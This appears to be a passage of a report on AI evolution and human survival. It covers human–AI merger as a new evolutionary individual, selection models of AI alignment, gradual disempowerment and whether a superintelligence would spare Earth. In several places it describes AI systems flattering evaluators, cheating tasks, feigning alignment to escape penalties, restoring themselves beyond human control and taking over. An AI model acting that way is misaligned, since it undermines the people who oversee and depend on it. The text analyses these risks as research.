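Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on objective tasks, with a limit on the reward, instead of on human judgement. This would remove the benefit of flattering a human evaluator, but systems might still find a way to cheat the task, as the programs in Avida did when Ofria measured their copying speed objectively. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't change their designs in response to what people or other systems do. An AI system that learned how its evaluators think might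 therefore be harder to control than any program in the model.

Boudry and Friederich end their paper by suggesting that natural selection might lose most of its importance on Earth as intelligence increases. Humans have already used their intelligence to bring much of evolution under control, through farming, medicine and deliberate design. Boudry and Friederich expect greater intelligence to continue this trend, because a superintelligence would have no reason to leave its own development to chance.

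But selection doesn't need chance. Harris's programs make no random copying errors, and selection still determines which lineages last. If several superintelligences followed different plans and competed for the same chips and energy, the plans that led to the most descendants would become the most common, whether or not their designers cared about having descendants. A singleton could stop this by controlling all reproduction, including its own, but even one group of copies outside its control could restart selection.

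## Could humans and AI merge into a new kind of individual?

So far, this report has treated humans and AI systems as separate lineages, with people either breeding the machines or losing control of them. But evolution has sometimes merged separate lineages, and every animal cell descends from such a merger. If humans and AI merged in this way, neither would have replaced the other, but people could still lose most of their independence.

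### How parts become an individual

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in the history of life. (Szathmáry later co-wrote the PNAS paper on evolvable AI.) As Mills and colleagues explain, the two biologists mainly looked for changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also noticed that things that had reproduced independently before a transition could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes into complex cells, cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies.

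Critics objected that the list mixed different kinds of event. Its last entry, the change from primate societies to human societies through language, doesn't fit the pattern, because humans still reproduce individually. Biologists have since focused on transitions in individuality, in which the larger unit reproduces as a whole.

A group is an individual in this sense if Lewontin's three conditions apply to the group itself. Honeybee colonies meet them because colonies differ from one another, some leave more daughter colonies than others, and daughter colonies resemble the ones they came from. Human societies also differ and compete, but they don't leave offspring in this way. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain.

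The parts of an individual can still compete. A cancer cell multiplies faster than its neighbours and may kill the body they all depend on. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that no transition could have been stable unless something limited such conflicts. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists three common mechanisms. One is a bottleneck, as when an animal grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells are almost genetically identical. Another is policing, as when worker bees eat eggs that other workers have laid. The third is a division of labour in which only some members reproduce.

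An experiment that Rainey describes shows how selection on groups can overcome selection on their members. His colleagues put equal numbers of two bacterial strains, one glowing red and the other green, into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mix and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. The new wells did not reliably inherit the even mix, because 100 cells drawn from it by chance can easily include anywhere from 40 to 60 red ones. Green cells also grew faster. Both strains survived when the researchers chose wells by colour, but when they chose at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds.

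The wells relied on the researchers to reproduce them. Rainey calls this kind of outside support scaffolding. Computer models suggest that cells kept under such conditions could evolve ways of maintaining the mix on their own, after which the group would no longer need the scaffold. He thinks laws and customs could serve as a similar scaffold for humans and AI.

### What became of the mitochondrion

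Mitochondria, which release most of the energy our cells get from food, began when a free-living bacterium joined another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants lost genes, some of which moved to what is now the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria now have 37 genes, only 13 of which code for proteins. A mitochondrion uses more than a thousand proteins, so it depends on the nucleus for about 99% of them.

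Mitochondria still divide inside cells, but they normally reach the next generation only through the mother's egg. A mitochondrion that stops a woman from having children therefore has no descendants in the next generation. Rainey points out that inheritance from both parents would probably cause harmful conflict. For example, baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, and some of its mitochondria have badly damaged DNA that passes to almost all the offspring, even though those offspring grow slowly.

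The bacterium was very successful if measured by its number of descendants, since many human cells contain hundreds or thousands of mitochondria. But these descendants can no longer live on their own. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes this as typical of parts that have become fully dependent on one another.

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion had no mind, so we can't learn from its history what merging into a new kind of individual would be like for a person. If we judged human survival the way we judge the mitochondrion's, ten billion healthy people who made no decisions of their own would count as having survived. Most people would want to know whether they could still think for themselves, disagree and leave.

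### One evolutionary individual

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in PNAS whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. Bownds (2025) reprints their opening paragraphs in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system that operates throughout society, advising people and learning from them. It might not be able to replicate, but it would probably modify its own code. Economic and other pressures would favour systems that lasted and coordinated people well.

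The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) suggests that in such a future, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. People would then have roughly the role of mitochondria in a cell, and AI that of the nucleus. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes people as possible "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

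Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a merger. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they have access to. People train AI, which then changes how they behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. But these are signs of dependence, which isn't enough to create a new individual. People have depended on wheat for thousands of years without becoming a single organism with it.

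Hochberg said the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. He is right that the larger units were more complex and stable, but a stable whole can be bad for its parts. A worker bee's body, for example, is adapted to serve a colony in which she will probably never reproduce.

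### Individuals that arise from within

The two microbes that merged to form the complex cell began as separate lineages, whereas people made AI. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) asks whether something a lineage produces can later join with it to form a new individual. Rainey calls this an autogenic transition, meaning one that arises from within.

Living things often produce new parts without becoming new individuals. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the extra copy may take on a new function, but it stays part of the same organism. In rare cases the product escapes control, and it can then become either a parasite or a partner. One cancer of dogs began in a single animal's cells and now spreads from dog to dog as a parasite with its own evolutionary history. In laboratory experiments with microbes, however, mutant cells that exploited a group have also helped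 it reproduce, somewhat as eggs and sperm do for animals.

Rainey considers three routes for humans and AI:

| Type of AI | How it continues | Would it create a new individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Developers update it, but it has no offspring | No, though it could change how humans evolve |
| Replicating | It evolves as a separate lineage that forms partnerships with people | Possibly, if human and AI reproduction become linked |
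| Inherited | A reliable rule passes it from parents to children | Possibly, because human–AI pairs could then reproduce and evolve |

He places today's large language models broadly in the first row. The global system that he and Hochberg described in 2025 also belongs there, so it could make a transition more likely but could not complete one by itself. A borderline case would arise if institutions allowed people to have children only if they were attached to a particular AI system. Even then, the AI would persist but only the human would reproduce.

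Replicating AI would first have to become a lineage of its own, which carries the dangers of going feral. People and AI would then need ways to punish or avoid bad partners, because their interests could diverge. Schönfeldt notes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could enter such a transition. Rainey regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

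### What AI inheritance would require

In 2023 Rainey described a simple way to make AI hereditary. A law would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's devices. Human DNA would not have to change. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children, and those children inherited both, selection would act on the combination.

Parts of this already happen when parents hand down phones with their apps and data. But families also hand down hammers, and Rainey considers the objection that AI is just another tool. He replies that AI can learn from a person and respond at once, so the two could become dependent on each other much faster. This is a good reason to expect rapid change, but without the rule of transmission the pair is not hereditary, however quick or clever the AI is.

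Humans and AI do not reproduce together today. Someone can change assistants in an afternoon, and a company can update the same model for millions of unrelated families overnight. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that when unrelated lineages merge, they must start reproducing together instead of separately. Rainey makes a similar point about the microbes in and on our bodies. We could evolve as units with our microbes if we got all of them from our mothers, but we also pick up others.

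Even occasional switching would make inheritance unreliable. Suppose people receive an AI system in childhood, have a 10% chance of replacing it each year, and pass on whatever they have after 25 years. Only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, would pass on the system they had inherited. If the chance were 1% a year, 78% would pass it on, but after ten generations only 8% of family lines would still have the original system. A law could forbid switching, but few people would want to keep software that was several generations old.

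Selection on families would also be slow. Even with a 5% advantage, a rare variant would take more than two thousand years to spread to half of humanity. At four generations a year, AI models would go through more than eight thousand generations in that time. Families could keep up by inheriting only memories and settings, which Rainey's rule allows, while companies replaced the underlying model. But then anything the companies changed for everyone would not be part of what a family inherits.

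A deeper obstacle is that AI can spread without its users having children. If an assistant were so entertaining that its users never started families, a company could still sell it to millions more people, whereas a mitochondrion with that effect would disappear with its host. For human and AI interests to align as the partners' interests do in a cell, an AI system's future copies would have to depend mainly on its user's descendants.

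Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable" in 2023. Governments could create the rule quickly, since it requires little new technology, but the evolution that followed would take many human generations. He also worried that governments or religious groups would alter what children inherit to serve their own ends. They could do that within a single generation, without natural selection.

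Businesses might become new individuals sooner. Rainey (2026) notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training and decision-making in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system elsewhere and recruit new staff for it. The market would favour companies that produced successful copies of themselves, and those companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's instructions.

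This avoids the delay between human generations, and franchises already do something similar with manuals. But the staff would join from outside, so they would be more like microbes that a body picks up after birth than like mitochondria. They could still have families and perhaps change jobs. Their independence would depend on whether they could make a living elsewhere.

Rainey warns that having made AI would not protect us from becoming subordinate to it. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the controlling nucleus and the bacterium became the cell's power supply. Selection on a human–AI individual could likewise give control to either partner, and we don't know which it would be.

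### Looser ways of joining

A person can lose independence to AI even if the two don't reproduce together. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) classifies human–AI pairs by the complexity of the AI, the depth of the exchange and how much control the person keeps.

The loosest pairs are "instrumental". They include a person with a robot vacuum cleaner or with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. The person makes the decisions and can put the tool away, so they lose almost none of their independence.

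In a "co-operative" pair, such as a researcher working with a language model, both partners contribute ideas, and the arrangement lasts only while their goals overlap. The person can leave, but leaving becomes harder if they have stopped practising skills they would need. Solé and colleagues cite evidence that people who rely on external memory and automated advice put more of their effort into checking and judging. That leaves people an important job, provided they still know enough to spot mistakes.

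In an "integrated" pair, a person and an AI are so tightly connected that they perceive and decide together, perhaps through a brain implant or constant conversation with a language model. If the person can still understand and correct what the pair does, the close contact may help them catch errors sooner. If they can't, the pair becomes what Solé and colleagues call a "humanbot". For example, a lonely person might tell a chatbot that the neighbours are spying on them, and the chatbot might agree and suggest more evidence, which makes the next conversation worse. Solé and colleagues stress that this can happen to intelligent people, because the problem is a loss of control over the interaction.

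A humanbot can form within one lifetime, long before humans and AI could evolve into a single individual. Humans and AI could also evolve into a single individual without sharing a mind. Bees in a colony have separate brains, and people in a human–AI composite might likewise keep their own thoughts while losing control over reproduction. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would turn such a composite into one thinking individual. Solé and colleagues add that close ties between humans and AI don't guarantee a stable higher-level individual.

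Kurzweil, whose fifth epoch is a merger of people and technology, expects a much closer physical connection. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will link neurons to computers, and that the non-biological part of a person's intelligence will eventually become far larger than the biological part. If the two parts started equal and the non-biological part doubled every year while the brain stayed the same, the brain would do about 0.1% of the person's thinking after ten years.

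The organic part of a merged individual could be a small share of the whole and still have a large influence. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people have reached adulthood without one. The organic part would still need to be able to set goals, refuse a decision and survive being disconnected from the machine. Someone who had stored most of their memories in the machine might not survive disconnection as the same person.

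*Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* describes a similar prediction by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that people will either merge with a non-organic system or have their brains replaced by intelligent software. An organic mind may survive a merger in some form, but complete replacement leaves no organic mind, even if the software remembers being one. Under Bernal's scheme of swapping brain cells for synthetic parts, a merger could become a replacement so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

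### An explosion made of many minds

Humans and AI could also remain separate minds within a shared society. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of one giant mind improving itself. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, and language let people build on knowledge without having to rediscover it. Writing and bureaucracy then made institutions more capable than their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy.

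They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They call teams of people and AI agents "centaurs", and one person might belong to several in a day. This intelligence explosion would have no final stage, because it would extend a series of explosions and they give no reason why the series must stop.

Evans and Agüera y Arcas draw part of their evidence from an earlier study, done with other researchers, of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason in text before answering. The text often resembled a debate between people with different views, although nobody had trained the models to debate. The models reasoned better when the researchers encouraged such conversation, so it seems to be part of the reason they do well on hard problems. The result supports the claim that good reasoning benefits from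 disagreement, but it gives little reason to think that power will be spread among many systems, because a debate inside one model still belongs to one system with one owner.

Evans and colleagues also appeal to the major transitions, but language and writing did not make people reproduce as parts of a larger unit. Their "explosions" are closer to the entry that critics removed from the original list of transitions. This weakens the biological comparison, but it is encouraging for organic minds, because people have used language and writing for thousands of years and still have their own children.

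They write that "humans remain in the loop", with people and AI filling different roles in shared institutions. They compare this to a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge or a jury does, whoever fills the role. So the institution could also keep working if AI took over every role. To keep people in it, somebody would have to reserve roles for them, as many countries reserve jury service for their own citizens.

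The number of agents would also make human oversight difficult. A trillion agents would be about 125 for each person alive. If everyone spent one minute a day checking each of their agents, it would take each person just over two hours a day. With ten trillion agents, it would take almost 21 hours. Evans and colleagues therefore want AI systems to check one another, for instance with a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring software. People would then rely on AI to detect when other AI had gone wrong, and they would need some way to test the auditing systems.

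## Can organic minds survive alongside AI?

In a society with trillions of AI agents, people would rely on AI for almost everything, even to check other AI. Samuel Butler expected that machines would depend on people too, and thought this would protect us. In his 1863 letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, he compared us to the horses, dogs, cattle and sheep that people depend on and, on the whole, treat kindly.

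Butler also thought this protection could end. He wrote that machines would depend on us entirely until they developed reproductive organs of their own, and that this might happen because people would gain from it. It hasn't happened so far, since no machine can yet build its own hardware from raw materials. In another letter two years later, Butler called it a mistake to think of machines as living things that would triumph over humanity. He now described them as extra limbs of the human body, so there would be no separate race of machines to treat us well or badly.

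The animals in Butler's comparison have had mixed fortunes since. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply. Horses survived, but most had existed only because people had a use for them. Usefulness can keep a species numerous without keeping its members safe. Cattle are still useful and number more than a billion, but farmers kill most of them young.

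### A reason for AI to help people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when Butler's conjecture would hold if AI systems evolved by natural selection. They model AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. An instance earns money and attention, which it can use to create more instances. A self-directed instance uses everything it earns to replicate. An aligned instance uses a share of its earnings, c, to provide people with a service such as public health. "Aligned" here means that the behaviour benefits people, whether or not a developer intended it.

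Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as a family of models. The trait they inherit is the share of instances that take the aligned action.

An AI lineage gains no advantage over its rivals by helping people in general. Healthier and richer people can support more AI of every kind, so self-directed lineages benefit as much as aligned ones without using any resources to help. For alignment to spread, people must reward helpful lineages more than others.

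Lo and Zhao suggest that helping people could work as insurance for AI instances. Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all at once. Such a shock occurs with probability p in each AI generation, a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year. People then restore some instances, and may prefer those that have helped them.

Suppose shocks come once in 50 generations on average, helping reduces reproduction by 10%, and people restore every aligned instance and no others. The table shows each lineage's size after 50 generations with exactly one shock, as a percentage of the size it would have reached if helping had not reduced reproduction and people had restored every instance.

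| Share of instances that help people | Size after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps dies out at the shock. The one that always helps survives it intact, but produces 10% fewer new instances in each of the other 49 generations, which leaves it at about 0.6% (0.9⁴⁹) of the size it would otherwise have reached. The lineage in which a fifth of the instances help does best, because it produces only 2% fewer instances a generation and part of it survives the shock. This can happen without any instance planning it or caring about people.

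In reality, people will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and AI may be able to restore itself. Let s be the chance that people restore an aligned instance, and 1 − s the chance that they restore a self-directed one. At s = 0.5 they choose blindly, and at s = 1 they make no mistakes. Let r be the difference between the two chances, which is 2s − 1. Finally, let h_H be people's capacity to restore instances and h_A the lineage's capacity to do so by itself. The aligned share that selection favours is then

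f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is more than one. The value of the insurance is p/c, which is 20% in the example. The rest of the formula subtracts the help that people give to self-directed instances by mistake and the help that AI no longer needs.

### When AI stops needing help

Two thresholds follow from this formula. Selection favours some alignment only if people choose accurately enough:

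s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

For a given accuracy, it also requires AI to be dependent enough:

h_A/h_H < rp/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With the same shock rate and cost, people must choose with at least 86% accuracy if AI cannot restore itself. If AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the required accuracy rises to 93%. Lo and Zhao calculate that once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well, no alignment survives, however accurate people are. So this kind of protection can disappear long before AI becomes independent.

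AI might cross that threshold by investing in its own repairs. If money spent on backups protects more instances than the same money spent on helping people, selection favours backups, and the aligned share in the model drops straight to zero.

Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose AI can restore itself 2% as well as people can, and people have a fixed amount of help to give. If the number of AI instances grows tenfold, each gets a tenth as much human help, so the ratio of self-restoration to human help rises to 20%, very close to the limit.

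People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking an AI system's work takes effort, but everyone may benefit from better AI, including people who never check. In that case, Lo and Zhao find that selection among people eliminates the careful ones. If careful people keep enough of the benefit, and enough others are careful too, carefulness can spread instead. Selection among people takes many generations, but customers and companies can copy each other's carelessness within a year, so the problem could arise much faster than in the model.

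A simpler remedy is to reward help in ordinary times as well as after failures. Selection favours complete alignment if the extra reward makes up for what an instance loses by helping. With 90% accuracy, r is 0.8, so a reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal output would offset a 10% loss. But people would have to be able to keep providing the reward as AI grew.

### Enough alignment to survive

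Some alignment may still be too little for people. In Lo and Zhao's model the human population grows at a steady rate on its own. Aligned AI activity adds to that growth and self-directed activity reduces it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they become, people need an aligned share greater than

f_req = β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

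where β₊ is the good that aligned activity does and β₋ is the harm that self-directed activity does.

If aligned activity does nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm, people need 10% of activity to be aligned to survive in the long run. With a 2% shock rate, a 10% cost, 90% accuracy and AI that can barely restore itself, selection favours an aligned share of only about 8%, which preserves some helpful behaviour but not enough. If the good and the harm were equal, people would need a 50% share, and selection would favour at most 20% even with perfect accuracy.

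The human population then falls towards zero if AI can grow faster than people without their help. In the model, this can't happen if AI cannot restore itself at all, because a smaller human population makes fewer repairs, so shocks shrink the AI population and people recover. This is the part of Butler's conjecture that holds up best, though AI's dependence on people only prevents their extinction.

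A little independence removes even that protection. An AI population that grew by half in every ordinary generation would multiply about 400 million times in 49 generations. It could keep growing in the long run if slightly more than one instance in 400 million survived each shock. A real population might have fewer than 400 million instances, in which case a shock this severe would probably wipe it out.

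Luck also affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran a set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, varying only the shocks. Human growth increased people's capacity to restore AI, which increased alignment, while AI growth made self-directed behaviour more harmful. In 52% of the runs, alignment rose above the required share within ten human generations. In one example where people lost, a single shock hit AI in the first generation, while in one where they won, five did.

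Direct control helps only up to a point. In Lo and Zhao's example, people reduce the replication of instances they judge to be self-directed, but are wrong 10% of the time. Honest compliance does best if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a harsher penalty, instances that spend resources on looking aligned do better, because people still penalize some honest instances by mistake. Alignment can also decline after control ends. If helping reduces an instance's replication by 5% per AI generation, people restore instances without regard to their behaviour, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its initial value.

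Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself, and alignment was sufficient in only 2.4% of them. When they made shocks more common, helping less burdensome, people more accurate and the required share lower, the figure rose to 99.7%. They warn that these are not probabilities of human survival. The results vary so much with the assumptions that the model is better for identifying which factors matter than for forecasting.

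The model has other limits. It assumes that instances act independently, but copies of one AI system may all behave alike. In that case a few helpful instances cannot protect a lineage, and selection usually favours complete alignment or none. The main results also assume that AI adapts to new conditions at once, but in some of Lo and Zhao's simulations it took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to full adaptation. The model's AI systems do not anticipate what people will do or try to influence them, as capable ones might. Its measure of human success is also narrow, because a population that lived like cattle would count as thriving as long as it grew.

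### Trade without a living wage

People could also stay useful to AI by trading with it. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained the principle of comparative advantage, which is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose a machine can write 100 programs or carry out 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one program or carry out one repair. For each repair, the machine gives up five programs it could have written, while the person gives up only one. If they trade at three programs for a repair, the person gets three programs for an hour's work instead of one. The machine's owner gets a repair by giving up three programs instead of five, so both gain.

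Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trading, but the person's gain may still be too small to live on. The owner will never pay more than five programs for a repair. If machines become so common that a program sells for one cent, a repair is worth at most five cents and a ten-hour day earns at most 50 cents. If a day's food costs five dollars, the person cannot survive on that wage.

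Someone with land could grow their own food instead of relying on wages, but the land may be worth more to a machine. If solar panels on a field earn 100 dollars a day and a farmer's crops earn ten, a landlord who cares only about income will replace the farmer. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He argues that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. It did not protect horses when cars arrived, or make it more profitable for European settlers to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

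The result is different if the farmer owns the field. They could rent it to the machine's owner for up to 100 dollars a day, buy food and have plenty left. People who own land, shares or computers could live well after their labour had lost its value. Some people might also earn a living from work that customers want a human to do, as chess players do even though programs beat them. Most of those customers would be people, who would also need an income. In the long run, survival through the economy depends mainly on who owns property and whether governments protect that ownership.

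### How people could lose influence gradually

Governments have had practical reasons to protect people, whom they have needed as taxpaying workers, as soldiers and as officials to carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove these reasons one at a time, until people no longer had any real influence over the institutions that govern their lives. This would not require a sudden takeover or an AI system that wanted power.

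The argument covers the economy, the state and culture. Companies pay attention to people partly because they need workers and customers. A state funded by AI companies would need its citizens' cooperation less, as some oil-rich states already do. People have so far produced and passed on nearly all culture, which has limited how far it could drift from what people can live with. AI could take over much of this work, and each decision to replace people might make sense for whoever made it.

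These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that employed few people could spend their profits lobbying for laws that favoured machines, and AI-written media could make those laws popular. Voters would keep their formal rights, but might depend on AI to tell them what was happening and to carry out their decisions.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have pensions, property and much political influence. But the younger people who do the work expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in treating the retired well. AI systems would not have this reason to treat humans well, because they do not expect to become human. Still, the example shows that a group can keep its rights after it stops being economically useful, if the institutions that protect it remain strong. Governments might use AI to strengthen those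 institutions, for example by helping citizens understand and challenge official decisions.

Lo and Zhao model one way people could lose control of AI without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose that people who can manage without AI have 30% fewer children than others in ordinary times, but are the only ones who have children when AI fails. If AI fails once in ten human generations, selection favours independence in about a third of people (10% divided by 30%). In one of their examples, 40% of people must be independent to punish self-directed AI effectively, so a third would be too few. If AI failed only once in a hundred human generations, the independent share would drop to about 3%. More reliable AI could therefore leave people less able to correct it, unless governments paid for training and equipment that most people rarely needed.

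### A single order that limits competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom worries about what competition might do to minds even if none of them wanted to harm people. He imagines a population of uploads, human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this makes them more efficient, and the eventual result may be a productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, hobbies, humour, art and play stop being useful, and minds that do nothing but work gradually replace the rest.

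Small disadvantages can have this effect. If two groups start at the same size, but one spends 10% of its resources on enjoying life while the other invests everything in growth, the first shrinks by 10% relative to the second each generation. After 50 generations it is about half a percent as large (0.9⁵⁰). In Lo and Zhao's model, human help can make up for a similar disadvantage, but in Bostrom's scenarios nothing does.

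Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single decision-making order that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. A singleton could take 10% from groups that invest everything in growth, which would remove their advantage over groups that also enjoy life. It could also guarantee people an income, reserve land for them or forbid AI systems to copy themselves without permission. Competing states would struggle to keep such rules, because each would fall behind any rival that dropped them.

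The same power makes a singleton dangerous. If it became a tyranny, no outside country could defeat it or take in refugees, and advanced surveillance might make a revolt impossible. If it made a serious mistake, there would be no society with different policies to learn from. Its founders could also fix their values in place for a very long time. A singleton run by an AI indifferent to people would be worse, because people could not turn to a rival AI for protection.

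Several governments could instead try to enforce a few common rules, such as limits on self-copying AI. This arrangement would be less likely to become a single tyranny, but competition would continue wherever the rules didn't apply. Bostrom is right that unrestricted competition could destroy much of what people value, but whether a singleton would protect it depends on who sets up the singleton and whether anyone can later correct it.

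### Older life and its successors

The history of life gives some grounds for optimism, because older forms such as bacteria and fish have survived alongside newer ones. By this reasoning, organic minds could survive alongside far more capable non-organic ones.

The record is less encouraging for individual species. Bacteria have survived as an enormous and varied group, but countless kinds have presumably died out. Humans are only one species, and large animals like us have done badly since people spread around the world. By one published estimate, wild mammals make up about 4% of the weight of all mammals, and humans and livestock make up almost all the rest. Rats and crows, which are clever and eat almost anything, do well in cities. Some organic minds may therefore be more likely to survive than ours.

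Older forms of life tend to survive when they need different things from newer ones. *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026) argues that this is true of people and AI. People live in a thin, wet layer at the Earth's surface, while AI, Stock thinks, does best in a cold vacuum, so it would prefer space and have little reason to compete with us for the planet. But in a vacuum, heat escapes only by radiation, so a 700-watt chip would need about one and a half square metres of radiator at room temperature. Data centres on Earth can use air and water for cooling, and the factories and power stations that supply them are here too. AI may eventually do better in space, but at present it competes with people for electricity and land.

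Stock also thinks AI would have no reason to get rid of us because we already serve it so well. People build its data centres, mine its minerals and work late into the night to improve it, and we are cheap. This is Butler's argument again, but Stock's own account of how AI could exterminate us undermines it. In that account, AI waits a hundred years while people build robots that can do everything humans do. By then it would no longer need our work, so although Stock does not expect AI to want to exterminate us, our safety would depend on its aims.

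Boudry's comparison of feral AI to parasites, which rarely wipe out their hosts, offers another reason for hope. A virus that needs living hosts to spread may leave fewer copies of itself if it kills too quickly, so viruses often evolve to become less deadly. Feral AI that depended on people to run power stations and build chips might face similar pressure.

A parasite that can live elsewhere is under much less pressure to spare any particular host. The chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of amphibians, has probably driven about 90 species to extinction, partly because it can survive in other species that tolerate the infection. Robots could similarly keep feral AI running after people had gone. The comparison therefore supports Butler's original condition, that people are protected only while machines depend on them.

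### What it would cost to spare the Earth

If AI no longer needed people, it might still leave them alone because doing so would cost so little. The Earth intercepts only a tiny part of the Sun's light. If R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, that part is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

πR²/4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ metres)² / [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ metres)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

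The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A spacefaring intelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy.

Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would not leave people the sunlight just because it could easily do without it. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about 170 billion dollars when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same fraction of that is 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but he won't unless he wants to. People could not simply buy the sunlight either, because they would have to offer something that a superintelligence could not produce more efficiently by using that sunlight itself.

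Random generosity would not help much either. Arnault could make about two billion gifts of $77 before he ran out of money, but there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on, so he would be very unlikely to choose any particular one.

This refutes the claim that the size of the solar system alone makes people safe. But sparing the Earth would still take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight preference for our survival might be enough. If it would give up a billionth of its resources for us and sparing the Earth took half a billionth, it would spare the Earth. People made the first AI systems and trained them largely on human writing, so later systems might keep some interest in us. Yudkowsky would not count on this, since he thinks nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a preference.

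He adds that a superintelligence that cared about us would not need much of the solar system to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take much more, but still only part of that sunlight. On this view, people's survival depends far more on whether AI cares about them than on how much energy it has.

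Yudkowsky thinks competition makes it unlikely that a superintelligence would be content with a few power stations and never try to collect all the Sun's light. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies also train AI to keep trying when a problem is difficult, because persistent systems are more useful. Even if many superintelligences were modest, a single ambitious one could still take the sunlight. He favours an international treaty to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, which would avoid relying on every system to be modest.

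The figure of one part in two billion covers only sunlight, and a superintelligence might value other resources more. According to the blog post *on eating the sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth, and that mass could in principle be used for computing. An AI that took the Sun apart would leave the Earth dark unless it lit the planet artificially. If it could turn matter completely into energy, the lighting would use only about two kilograms of matter a second, compared with the Sun's 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. But the AI would have to maintain the lighting for as long as people lived here, which is a bigger commitment than leaving a gap in a ring of collectors.

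An AI that wanted rock and metal for construction would give up more by leaving the Earth alone, since the Earth makes up about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. It might have to make that choice early, because until it has factories in space, it cannot use most of the Sun's energy or the metal of other planets. Until then, its mines, power stations and data centres would all be on Earth, and some of the land and electricity they used would otherwise have gone to people.

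## Would it be right for AI to succeed humanity?

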